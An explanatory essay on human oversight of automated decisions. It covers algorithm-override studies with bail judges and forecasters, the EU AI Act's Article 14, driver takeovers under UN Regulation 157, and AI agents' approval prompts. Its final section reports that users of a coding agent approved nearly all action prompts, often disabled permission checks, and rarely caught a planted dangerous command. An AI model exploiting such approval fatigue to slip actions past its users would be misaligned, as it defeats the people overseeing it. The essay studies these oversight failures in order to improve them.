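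In the earlier example, the AI's expected loss is 3 when it is 97% confident, and the loss from passing the case to a person is 7, so each case passed for practice adds a loss of 4. Passing 500 of them a year adds 2,000. If the practice keeps people's error rate at 5% instead of 7% on the 2,000 other cases they receive, it avoids a loss of 0.02 × 100 × 2,000 = 4,000. These numbers are invented, and researchers know least about the benefit of practice.

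### Patients who want a human

Many patients don't want an AI to decide alone. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,534 patients at a breast clinic. While 61% accepted having a radiologist and an AI read their mammogram, 67% objected to an AI as the only reader. Two-thirds would prefer a radiologist even if the AI were more accurate.

Women's attitudes vary by country. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* (2025) reports strong support in Sweden even for AI that decides alone, but less in the UK, the Netherlands and Italy. In *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (2026), most women wanted radiologists to read their scans without any AI assistance. The same paper notes that British women were least supportive of using AI for triage, which is how MASAI used it.

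Survey answers may not match what people do. Of the 80,160 women who came for screening during the first part of MASAI, only 127 (0.2%) opted out of the trial. That is good evidence that Swedish women will accept AI triage when a radiologist still reads every scan, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept an AI as the only reader, or whether women in Serbia would accept either.

Greater accuracy alone may not satisfy these patients, since many said they would prefer a radiologist anyway. A clinic could let them choose a human reader, though this would take some of the radiologists' time. That may still be better than using the AI for everyone if some women would otherwise stop coming for screening.

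## What happens when people can override the AI?

Under deferral, the system chooses which cases a person decides, whereas a right to override lets the person choose when to step in. Courts, hospitals and banks that use AI usually let their staff override it.

Letting people override a system can affect both their willingness to use it and the quality of the final decisions. These effects can conflict, because people may accept an algorithm more readily when they can change its answers, but their changes may make those answers worse.

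### Willingness to use the system

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues tested their suspicion that people avoid algorithms partly because they can't step in when the algorithm seems wrong. Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a math test, or how US states ranked by airline passengers, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, and knew its average error, which was 17.5 percentiles for the test scores. The table shows how many chose the model under different rules.

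| Experiment | No changes allowed | Small changes to every forecast | Unlimited changes to 10 of 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: test scores (288 people) | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| 2: air travel (1,040 people) | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| 3: test scores (816 people) | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | – |

How much freedom people had to adjust the forecasts hardly affected whether they chose the model. Being allowed to move a forecast by 2 percentiles gave them almost no control, since the model was typically off by 17.5, but it raised the share who chose the model by about 20 percentage points. In the third experiment, people who could move forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 5 on average.

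A fourth experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the effect persists after people have used the model. Some participants had to accept the model's first ten forecasts, while others could adjust them. Those who had to accept them were less satisfied and lost more confidence in the process after learning how large the errors were, although their errors were no larger than the other group's. Of the people who could adjust the forecasts, 30% then chose to leave the next ten entirely to the model, compared with 12% of the others.

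Adjusting often made the model's forecasts worse, so the right to adjust involves a tradeoff. Suppose the model is off by 18 percentiles on average and people working alone by 25, which is close to the results of the fourth experiment. If 47% of people use a model they can't change, the average error is 0.47 × 18 + 0.53 × 25 = 21.7. If 70% use an adjustable model and their changes add d to its error, the average is

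0.70 × (18 + d) + 0.30 × 25 = 20.1 + 0.70d

Letting people adjust the forecasts lowers the average error overall as long as their changes make those forecasts worse by less than about 2.3 percentiles. In the second half of the fourth experiment, people who chose to adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as those who left them alone, with average errors of 17.9 and 18.2 percentiles. People who chose to adjust freely were off by 20.3, so their changes added about 2 percentiles of error, nearly enough to cancel the gain. This comparison is rough because people chose their own method, but those randomly offered limited adjustments also did better than those offered unlimited ones.

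In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in a preregistered study with 280 people and a new task, predicting how many bikes a rental service would hire out in a given hour. The model was off by about 80 bikes on average. When people could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not change the predictions.

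The experiment also tested openness about how the model worked. About half the participants saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's predictions. Of those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% chose it after seeing the charts and 60.2% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The average error was slightly lower with the charts (109 bikes, compared with 116), but that difference was not significant either. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect that small.

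The charts described the model in general, and participants saw them once, before they knew they would have to choose. Explaining each prediction might do more. Still, the result suggests that people are more likely to accept an imperfect system if they can change its output a little than if they are told once how it works.

In this experiment, people who could adjust the predictions freely did at least as well as those who could adjust them only within a limit. Their average errors were 100 and 110 bikes, respectively, compared with the model's usual 80. Once people are using a system, letting them adjust its predictions may therefore reduce accuracy.

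### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

When a court gives its judges a risk score in every case, they have no choice about whether to use the algorithm, so the right to override it matters mainly for its effect on decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large US city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The law required the judges to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. For each defendant, they saw risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could overrule for any reason.

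Judges overrode the algorithm's recommendations in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and went against 12% of its recommendations to release.

Comparing raw misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and therefore riskier ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

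The judge may have detained some of those 80, and nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone with a low score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when free. For each range of scores, they plotted the misconduct rate among defendants under each judge against that judge's release rate, then extended the line to the point where a judge releases everyone.

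By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. That estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with six for the 90% figure, but other figures in the study support it. About 15.9% of the people who were released misbehaved, while the researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if released. This suggests that the judges detained people who were no riskier than those they released.

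A judge could do badly on this measure because she cares about something it leaves out. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only violent arrests, and again weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and got similar results. They also grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. These checks don't fully rule out that some judges, for example, release a risky defendant for the sake of the defendant's children, although the law did not allow them to consider that.

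### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges were more accurate than the algorithm and also tended to be fairer, meaning they had a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. The differences between judges were not just luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (correlation 0.64).

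The better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the others, or at different risk scores. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was among the better ones. Only police work did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked, such as details of the charges or signs of mental illness. The researchers built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' usual decisions using only the information available to the first. The better judges outperformed their imitations, so the extra information helped them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so their attempts to use extra information mostly added noise.

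Angelova and colleagues found several signs of how this happened, which they describe as suggestive:

- The weaker judges gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to strong ones, such as an aggravating factor in the case file.
- They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required treatment or counseling.
- In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

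The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to the chart that accompanies NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges' release rate did not fall in this way.

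These findings fit the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked but combined it badly with the AI's output. A person who overrides a system needs relevant information that the system lacks, and must give it the right weight.

### When the algorithm is the weaker party

An algorithm can also be worse than the person it advises. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomized trial of a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment, in which the court saw the tool's recommendation in half of the hearings. The court chose between cash bail, which requires a deposit, and a signature bond, which doesn't.

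Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. When the judge did not see the AI's recommendations, the judge's decisions differed from them about 30% of the time. Seeing them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. A decision counted as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would not have committed a new crime without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who then committed one.

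The tool never decided a case alone in the trial, but the researchers could calculate a range for how it would have performed. It would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. So would Llama 3, a 2024 language model that newer ones have since surpassed, when given the same information. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly better than the tool if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a missed new crime. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive.

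*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the full trial. Among people with the second-highest risk score for new crimes, 45% received a signature bond when the court saw the tool's output, compared with 58% when it did not. But 28% of people were involved in new criminal activity with the tool and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

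Danser and colleagues think the tool was probably poor at telling risky people from safe ones, and that bail probably had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail. If so, even perfect recommendations could not have changed outcomes much.

These results don't contradict those of Angelova and colleagues. Their comparison held the release rate fixed, so it tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin comparison also took harshness into account, and the tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank people better than a judge and still make worse decisions if its cutoff is in the wrong place. The tools also differed in quality. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the scores predicted misconduct well, while in Dane County the share of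 people who missed court barely rose with the score meant to predict it.

People can also notice when a particular score is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who decide which calls to a child maltreatment hotline to act on, using a tool that shows a risk score for each case. The workers changed their behavior when the tool arrived, but they followed its recommendation less often when the displayed score misstated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

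De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that full automation is risky and that people need some autonomy. They found that the workers were selective, as appropriate reliance requires, but they didn't establish that the workers' overrides were better than the tool's recommendations overall. The bail judges also chose which recommendations to override, and most of them chose badly. Hotline workers may have an advantage if the caller tells them things the tool doesn't use, whereas the bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

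### Recommendations as cover

A recommendation can change a decision without giving the person any new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges in Kentucky, where courts already used an algorithm's risk predictions. Recommendations were then added in some cases but not others, so she could separate the effect of the advice from that of the prediction. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

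Albright argues that recommendations change how much blame a judge faces for a mistake. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can expect less criticism if the official tool recommended release. Suppose she thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of reoffending. She weighs the effort and complaints from detaining him at 1, and the blame for releasing someone who reoffends at 6. The expected blame from release is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so she detains him. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame to 4, the expected blame falls to 0.8 and she releases him, even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

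Fear of blame can lead people to follow an algorithm as well as to override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making them better at using it, since misconduct barely changed.

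In the bail study with 62 judges, court staff could also recommend going against the algorithm, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to suggest detention. Staff may fear blame for a crime by someone released more than for a needless detention, which nobody can prove was needless. They may also have noticed real dangers that the algorithm missed. The judges' overrides were more balanced, with harsh ones in about 10% of all cases and lenient ones in 9%.

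### What the EU AI Act assumes about oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and courts. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand the system's capabilities and limitations, and monitor its operation
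- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, this was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The current date is in the latest consolidated text.

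The bail judges had most of what Article 14 requires. They were trained on the scoring system, could see the factors behind each score, and could overrule it freely, yet 90% of them did worse than the algorithm. Article 14 lists overreliance as a danger but doesn't mention these judges' main problem, which was overriding sound recommendations. It also seems hard to make people aware of automation bias with a notice, since the warnings that Vicente and Matute tested had mixed results.

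*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies. Green argues that people can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan.

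The bail court results support Green's claim that a right to override doesn't guarantee good decisions. But the child-welfare study is evidence against the stronger claim that people can't oversee an AI, since the workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones. In Dane County, removing the judge would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. A defender of Article 14 could also argue that a person who can reverse a decision gives the people affected someone to appeal to, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine.

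These objections weaken Green's diagnosis more than his proposal. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy will be right everywhere, because a policy's effect depends on the skill of the people overriding the AI. An agency can't judge that skill from the wording of a rule, so it would have to measure it, as Green's first stage requires.

### Designing the override

An override can be easy or hard to make, and its size can be limited or unlimited. Dietvorst and colleagues recommend letting people adjust every forecast by a small amount. This limit suits tasks like theirs, in which people had the same information as the model and large changes were usually mistakes. It would be a bad rule for someone who learns that a factory has burned down and needs to cut a sales forecast to zero.

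Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, in which experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced error and their small ones did not help. This suggests that the limit on adjustments should depend on whether the person has information that the system lacks. If they do, the design could allow large changes and discourage small ones.

Requiring a supervisor's approval makes overrides harder. The hotline workers still overrode wrong scores under such a rule, but Albright's findings suggest that agreeing with the system may already be the safer choice. It might be better to make overrides easy and record them. The organization should also record and review the cases in which people followed the system, because people will learn to follow bad advice if only overrides can lead to questions.

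Asking people why they overrode the system could help separate good overrides from bad ones. The better bail judges drew on facts such as a defendant's mental health, while the weaker ones drew on facts such as an out-of-state address. A form with the question "What information did you have that the system lacked?" would show which kind of fact a judge relied on. People may fill in such forms with stock phrases, especially when busy, so a short list of reasons with room for a comment may work better than an empty box. None of the studies here tested these ways of recording overrides.

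As in lending, feedback is one-sided, because a mistake can be seen only when the judge releases someone. Feedback based only on visible outcomes would therefore push judges towards detention. A court could avoid this by using the decisions of more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if detained people had been released, as Angelova and colleagues did.

Luck also makes it hard to evaluate a single judge, even with several years of data. The average judge in their study handled about 610 cases in nearly three and a half years and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of about 15%, chance alone would typically move a rate based on 500 people by about 1.6 percentage points. The average gap between the judges and the algorithm was only 2.4 points.

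Courts could get around this by recording the reasons for overrides. A court could pool all its judges' overrides that cite the same reason, such as an out-of-state address, and find out much sooner whether that reason predicts anything. It could then tell judges which reasons have led to better decisions than the algorithm's, and add the facts behind those reasons to the algorithm if it can collect them reliably.

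## Can a person take over when the system asks?

A bail judge chooses when to override an algorithm and has the case file in front of her. A driver whose car asks him to take over may have been watching a film, and has a few seconds to look up, work out what is wrong and act. Most of the evidence on sudden handoffs comes from studies of driving.

### What Level 3 asks of a driver

Engineers sort driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road. At Level 3, called conditional automation, the car also monitors the road, so the driver may look away and do something else but must resume control on request. Levels 4 and 5 don't rely on a person being ready to take over.

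FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, defines the person in a Level 3 car as someone who is able to drive and is receptive to requests to take over and to obvious vehicle failures. A related FAME entry, *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), gives the example of a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. When it encounters emergency crews sending traffic to an exit after a crash, it asks the person to drive. Under this definition, the person may ignore the road but must stay awake.

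### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has several steps, which can overlap:

1. The car reaches, or sees that it will reach, a situation it can't handle, and gives an alert by light, sound or vibration.
2. The driver notices the alert and looks back at the road.
3. The driver puts down whatever they were holding and moves their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
4. The driver works out what is happening, for example whether there is an obstacle ahead and whether the next lane is free.
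5. The driver brakes or steers.

Takeover time usually runs from the alert to the driver's first deliberate input, which many experiments define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The time budget runs from the alert to the moment the car reaches its limit. If the car gives an alert seven seconds before it would hit a stopped truck and the driver brakes after three, four seconds are left.

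A driver can take over quickly but poorly, for example by braking within two seconds without having checked the mirrors. Researchers therefore also measure how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how well the car keeps its lane and how close it comes to a collision. A review of 51 studies found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more drifting within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Urgent situations probably cause both the haste and the poor driving, so this doesn't show that drivers would do better by waiting.

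### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Average takeover times in the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

The table shows how much the average changed when the same study compared two conditions. Asterisks mark estimates based on five or fewer studies.

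| Condition | Compared with | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | Shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | Not using one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s* |
| Other traffic nearby | No traffic | +0.49 s* |
| Looking at something without holding it | No other task | +0.29 s |
| Alert given | No alert | −0.58 s |
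| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration | Visual alert only | −1.41 s* |

Drivers take over more slowly when they are given more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, average takeover times were 1.1 seconds when drivers had three seconds to respond and 3.0 seconds when they had seven. The slowest average in the collection comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. These drivers could presumably have acted sooner but had no reason to hurry, and could use the time to check their mirrors and adjust their seat. A long takeover time can therefore indicate a comfortable handoff, and Zhang and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for a short one.

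Handheld devices can delay a takeover. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the wheel than to notice and process the alert. They recommend banning drivers from using handheld devices where takeovers can be urgent, and suggest a mounted screen as a safer choice.

The review of 51 studies also found that alerts help, but its estimate of the effect is much higher, at 65% shorter takeover times. It also linked head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, to times about 15% shorter. The reviews disagree about urgency and traffic. The review of 51 studies linked urgent requests to longer takeover times and heavier traffic to shorter ones, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. The studies differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of traffic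 or urgency, so designers shouldn't rely on either finding about traffic.

How well drivers take over also depends on what they are doing before the request. In *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, 18 people drove a simulator on highways and city streets while listening to music, watching videos or summarizing news. They reacted more slowly in the city, and they were slowest to react and to look back at the road when summarizing news. Zhang and colleagues had found no significant effect of mentally demanding tasks as such. Both results could be right if summarizing also required people to read or type, but 18 drivers are too few to settle the question.

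### Why the average is too optimistic

Car companies should plan for drivers to take longer than 2.72 seconds, because several features of these experiments make that figure too low. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and people are about a second faster the second time. Studies also left out drivers who never responded, and only five used a real car.

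Takeovers on real roads can be faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. But those drivers were probably testing prototypes and watching the road, and Level 3 drivers don't have to watch the road.

Average takeover times hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, older drivers who were reading when the request came took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, and if they follow a log-normal curve, as such data often do, about 8% of these drivers would take more than seven seconds and about 1% more than ten. Some of these drivers were slow because the situation wasn't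 urgent, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

### How much notice is enough?

Experiments with distracted drivers often give them seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given seven seconds in one well-known experiment had a poor grasp of the situation, and that researchers in another study doubted this would be enough time for most people in real traffic. Researchers recommend time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds.

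Part of the disagreement comes from speed. Another study in the review found seven seconds' notice too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Researchers also have different goals. One study recommended ten seconds because that was safe without being inefficient, while older people in another preferred 45 seconds over 15. With too much notice, drivers who see nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it.

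Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer. Using the recommendations in ten studies, they calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total time budget of 8.65 seconds. The buffer is longer because the driver still has to steer around the obstacle or settle into the lane after first touching the brake. The estimate is rough because the studies used different standards for a good takeover.

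The system has to predict how well a driver will take over before it makes the request, when the driver may be doing something unrelated to driving. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023) describes an experiment in which 32 people played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car while sensors tracked their eyes, heart rate and skin. The skin's electrical conductance, which changes with arousal, was the best predictor of how well they took over. The predictions worked best with data from the 9 to 14 seconds before the takeover. The participants' average age was 26, so the method may not work as well for older drivers.

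### Out of the loop

The irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983 helps explain why a capable driver can struggle with a simple takeover. She was writing about industrial plants, where operators who only monitor a process lose practice and lack the up-to-date picture of it that they would have built by controlling it. Operators of manually controlled plants, she noted, would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, while a Level 3 driver gets about ten seconds to take over.

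In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, an early kind of AI program, which then failed. Those who had relied on it heavily knew less about the situation and took longer to decide without it. The loss was smaller when people had kept some control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving answers.

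Driving experiments fit this account. A driver who looks up from a phone can see the road at once, but doesn't know how fast the car behind is approaching or that the lane on the left has just closed. Drivers do better on their second takeover, which suggests that practice matters too. As cars improve, they will ask for help less often, so drivers will more often be out of practice when a request comes. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers rather than designing new kinds of alert, which may save little time.

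### What UN Regulation 157 requires

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation doesn't fix how many seconds before a hazard the request must come. It sets these rules instead:

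- For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds.
- For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem.
- The request must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration. Within four seconds it must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a physical cue such as vibration.
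- If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop itself, but may not begin this maneuver until ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.

During the ten seconds, the car keeps driving. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It should stop in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, but a car that can't change lanes by itself will stop in its own lane. It won't move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the engine is next started.

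At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 meters in ten seconds, and braking to a stop at the normal limit takes at least another 160 meters and nine seconds. If the car doesn't slow down during the first ten seconds, the takeover request for a planned event must come at least 19 seconds and 520 meters ahead. Nineteen seconds is well above any time budget in the usual recommended range.

Unplanned events can leave drivers too little time to take over. The regulation requires a car approved for 130 km/h to detect obstacles at least 150 meters ahead, a distance it covers in about four seconds at that speed. If the car detects a stationary obstacle at that distance, many drivers would not have time to look up, understand the scene and avoid it. The car must brake by itself, as hard as necessary, or steer away, and it may delay giving up control until the danger has passed.

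The driver therefore has ten seconds to take over before the car stops waiting, but not necessarily ten seconds' warning of a hazard. This limit compares well with the measurements. It is about seven seconds longer than the average takeover time and roughly matches the nine-second budget that follows from the figures in Liang and colleagues' review. If a driver needs longer, the car slows down, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard.

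The rule protects less well against drivers who respond quickly but badly. During a request, the system can hand over as soon as the driver holds the wheel and the car confirms that they are attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead is enough to count as attentive. A driver could meet this test after two seconds and still not know why the car issued the request.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available by monitoring signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. At least two of these signs must show that the driver has been available within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise the car must give a warning, followed by a takeover request if the driver hasn't reacted within 15 seconds. It must also request a takeover when the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. When a request begins, the car must turn off any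 film or game on its own screens. It can't turn off a phone in the driver's hand, even though holding a device slowed drivers much more than looking at something did.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One of them, a draft UN regulation, will count as adopted in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object, according to the United Nations (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a company's summary of the new framework, reports that systems relying on a person must verify that the person is ready before handing over, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. The rules also require clear guidance for users about the system's limitations, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*,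 a statement from FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations. Disclosing limitations this way may help drivers anticipate a request to take over. For example, a driver who has read that the system can't cope with roadworks may look up when the first cones appear. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers who could anticipate a request took over about half a second faster.

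### Lessons for other systems

Any system that has been doing a task alone will hand it to someone who hasn't been following, so it should give that person enough notice to understand the situation and then respond. A program that assigns hospital beds, for example, could warn staff when its confidence starts to fall, before it stops assigning beds. Very frequent warnings would be less effective, because people pay less attention to prompts they see all the time.

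Telling people why the system is asking them to take over should help them find the problem faster, though the evidence from driving is thin. Regulation 157 requires the car to show the driver when a failure affects the system, and to record the general type of event behind each takeover request. But its rules on these requests don't require the car to tell the driver about causes such as missing lane markings. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, alerts that showed where the hazard was didn't shorten takeover times, but they might still improve what drivers do next. In a second experiment by the AAA Foundation, with only 12 participants, a flashing red box on the side mirror pointed out vehicles about to enter the driver's blind spot. Drivers who saw it were less likely to hit a second hazard during the takeover.

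The ten-second rule works because the car can do something reasonably safe if nobody responds. Designers of other systems need to find a similar fallback before they decide whom to alert. A bank's program can leave a payment on hold, and a screening program can send an unopened scan to a second radiologist after an hour. An aircraft in flight can't just stop, and a system without a safe fallback shouldn't depend on a person who is free to look away.

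The system should also confirm that the person has taken control before giving it up. Under Regulation 157, if the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car issues a takeover request and keeps steering. Once the driver has switched the system off, it must not switch to a more limited form of automatic steering or speed control, which could leave the driver unsure who is steering. Outside driving, an employee might have to accept a case by name before the program stops working on it. Like a glance at the road, a click shows only that someone has responded. For decisions that allow more time, the program could ask the person to confirm the open problem, such as which patient still has no bed. None of the driving studies tested such a check.

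## How should an AI agent ask for approval and return control?

A self-driving car rarely asks for help, and its driver has only seconds to respond. An AI agent, which carries out tasks rather than only giving advice like a chatbot, may ask for permission dozens of times in an hour. Its user usually has plenty of time to answer but little patience for reading each request.

### Four points of handoff

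Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to fix the checkout page of her website. Control can pass between them at four points:

- Plan approval: before it starts, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and she accepts, changes or rejects the list.
- Action approval: the agent shows an approval prompt before a single step, such as deleting a file.
- Question: the agent lacks some information, such as whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount, and asks her for it.
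- Interruption or takeover: she steps in on her own initiative while the agent is working.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and distinguish interrupting an agent from taking over. Interrupting pauses or stops the agent, while taking over also means the user starts doing the work. Some systems let users write their own rules about which actions need approval. Others have a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise while the agent handles something sensitive, such as a banking site. Feng and colleagues caution that people who have to watch may still not pay attention.

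### What happens when an agent asks about every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts for single actions but rejected 39% of plans.

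If 97% of the actions were safe, a careful user would also approve 97%, so these figures alone don't show that people were careless. Rejecting a plan may mean only that the user prefers another approach. Still, plans are probably easier to judge, because an agent presents few of them, describes them in ordinary language, and has done little work that a rejection would waste.

Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off.

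To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of an automatic check on the same commands. The table is calculated from the published counts.

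| | Check stopped the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second review would have helped little. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers caught only 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 15% of those it stopped, so the dangers it missed seem to have been harder for people to notice too.

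Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check did equally well early and late. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of them even near the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

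The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose customer records are at risk might read prompts more carefully. But the testers knew they were under evaluation, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made them more likely to object. The true rate for developers at work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

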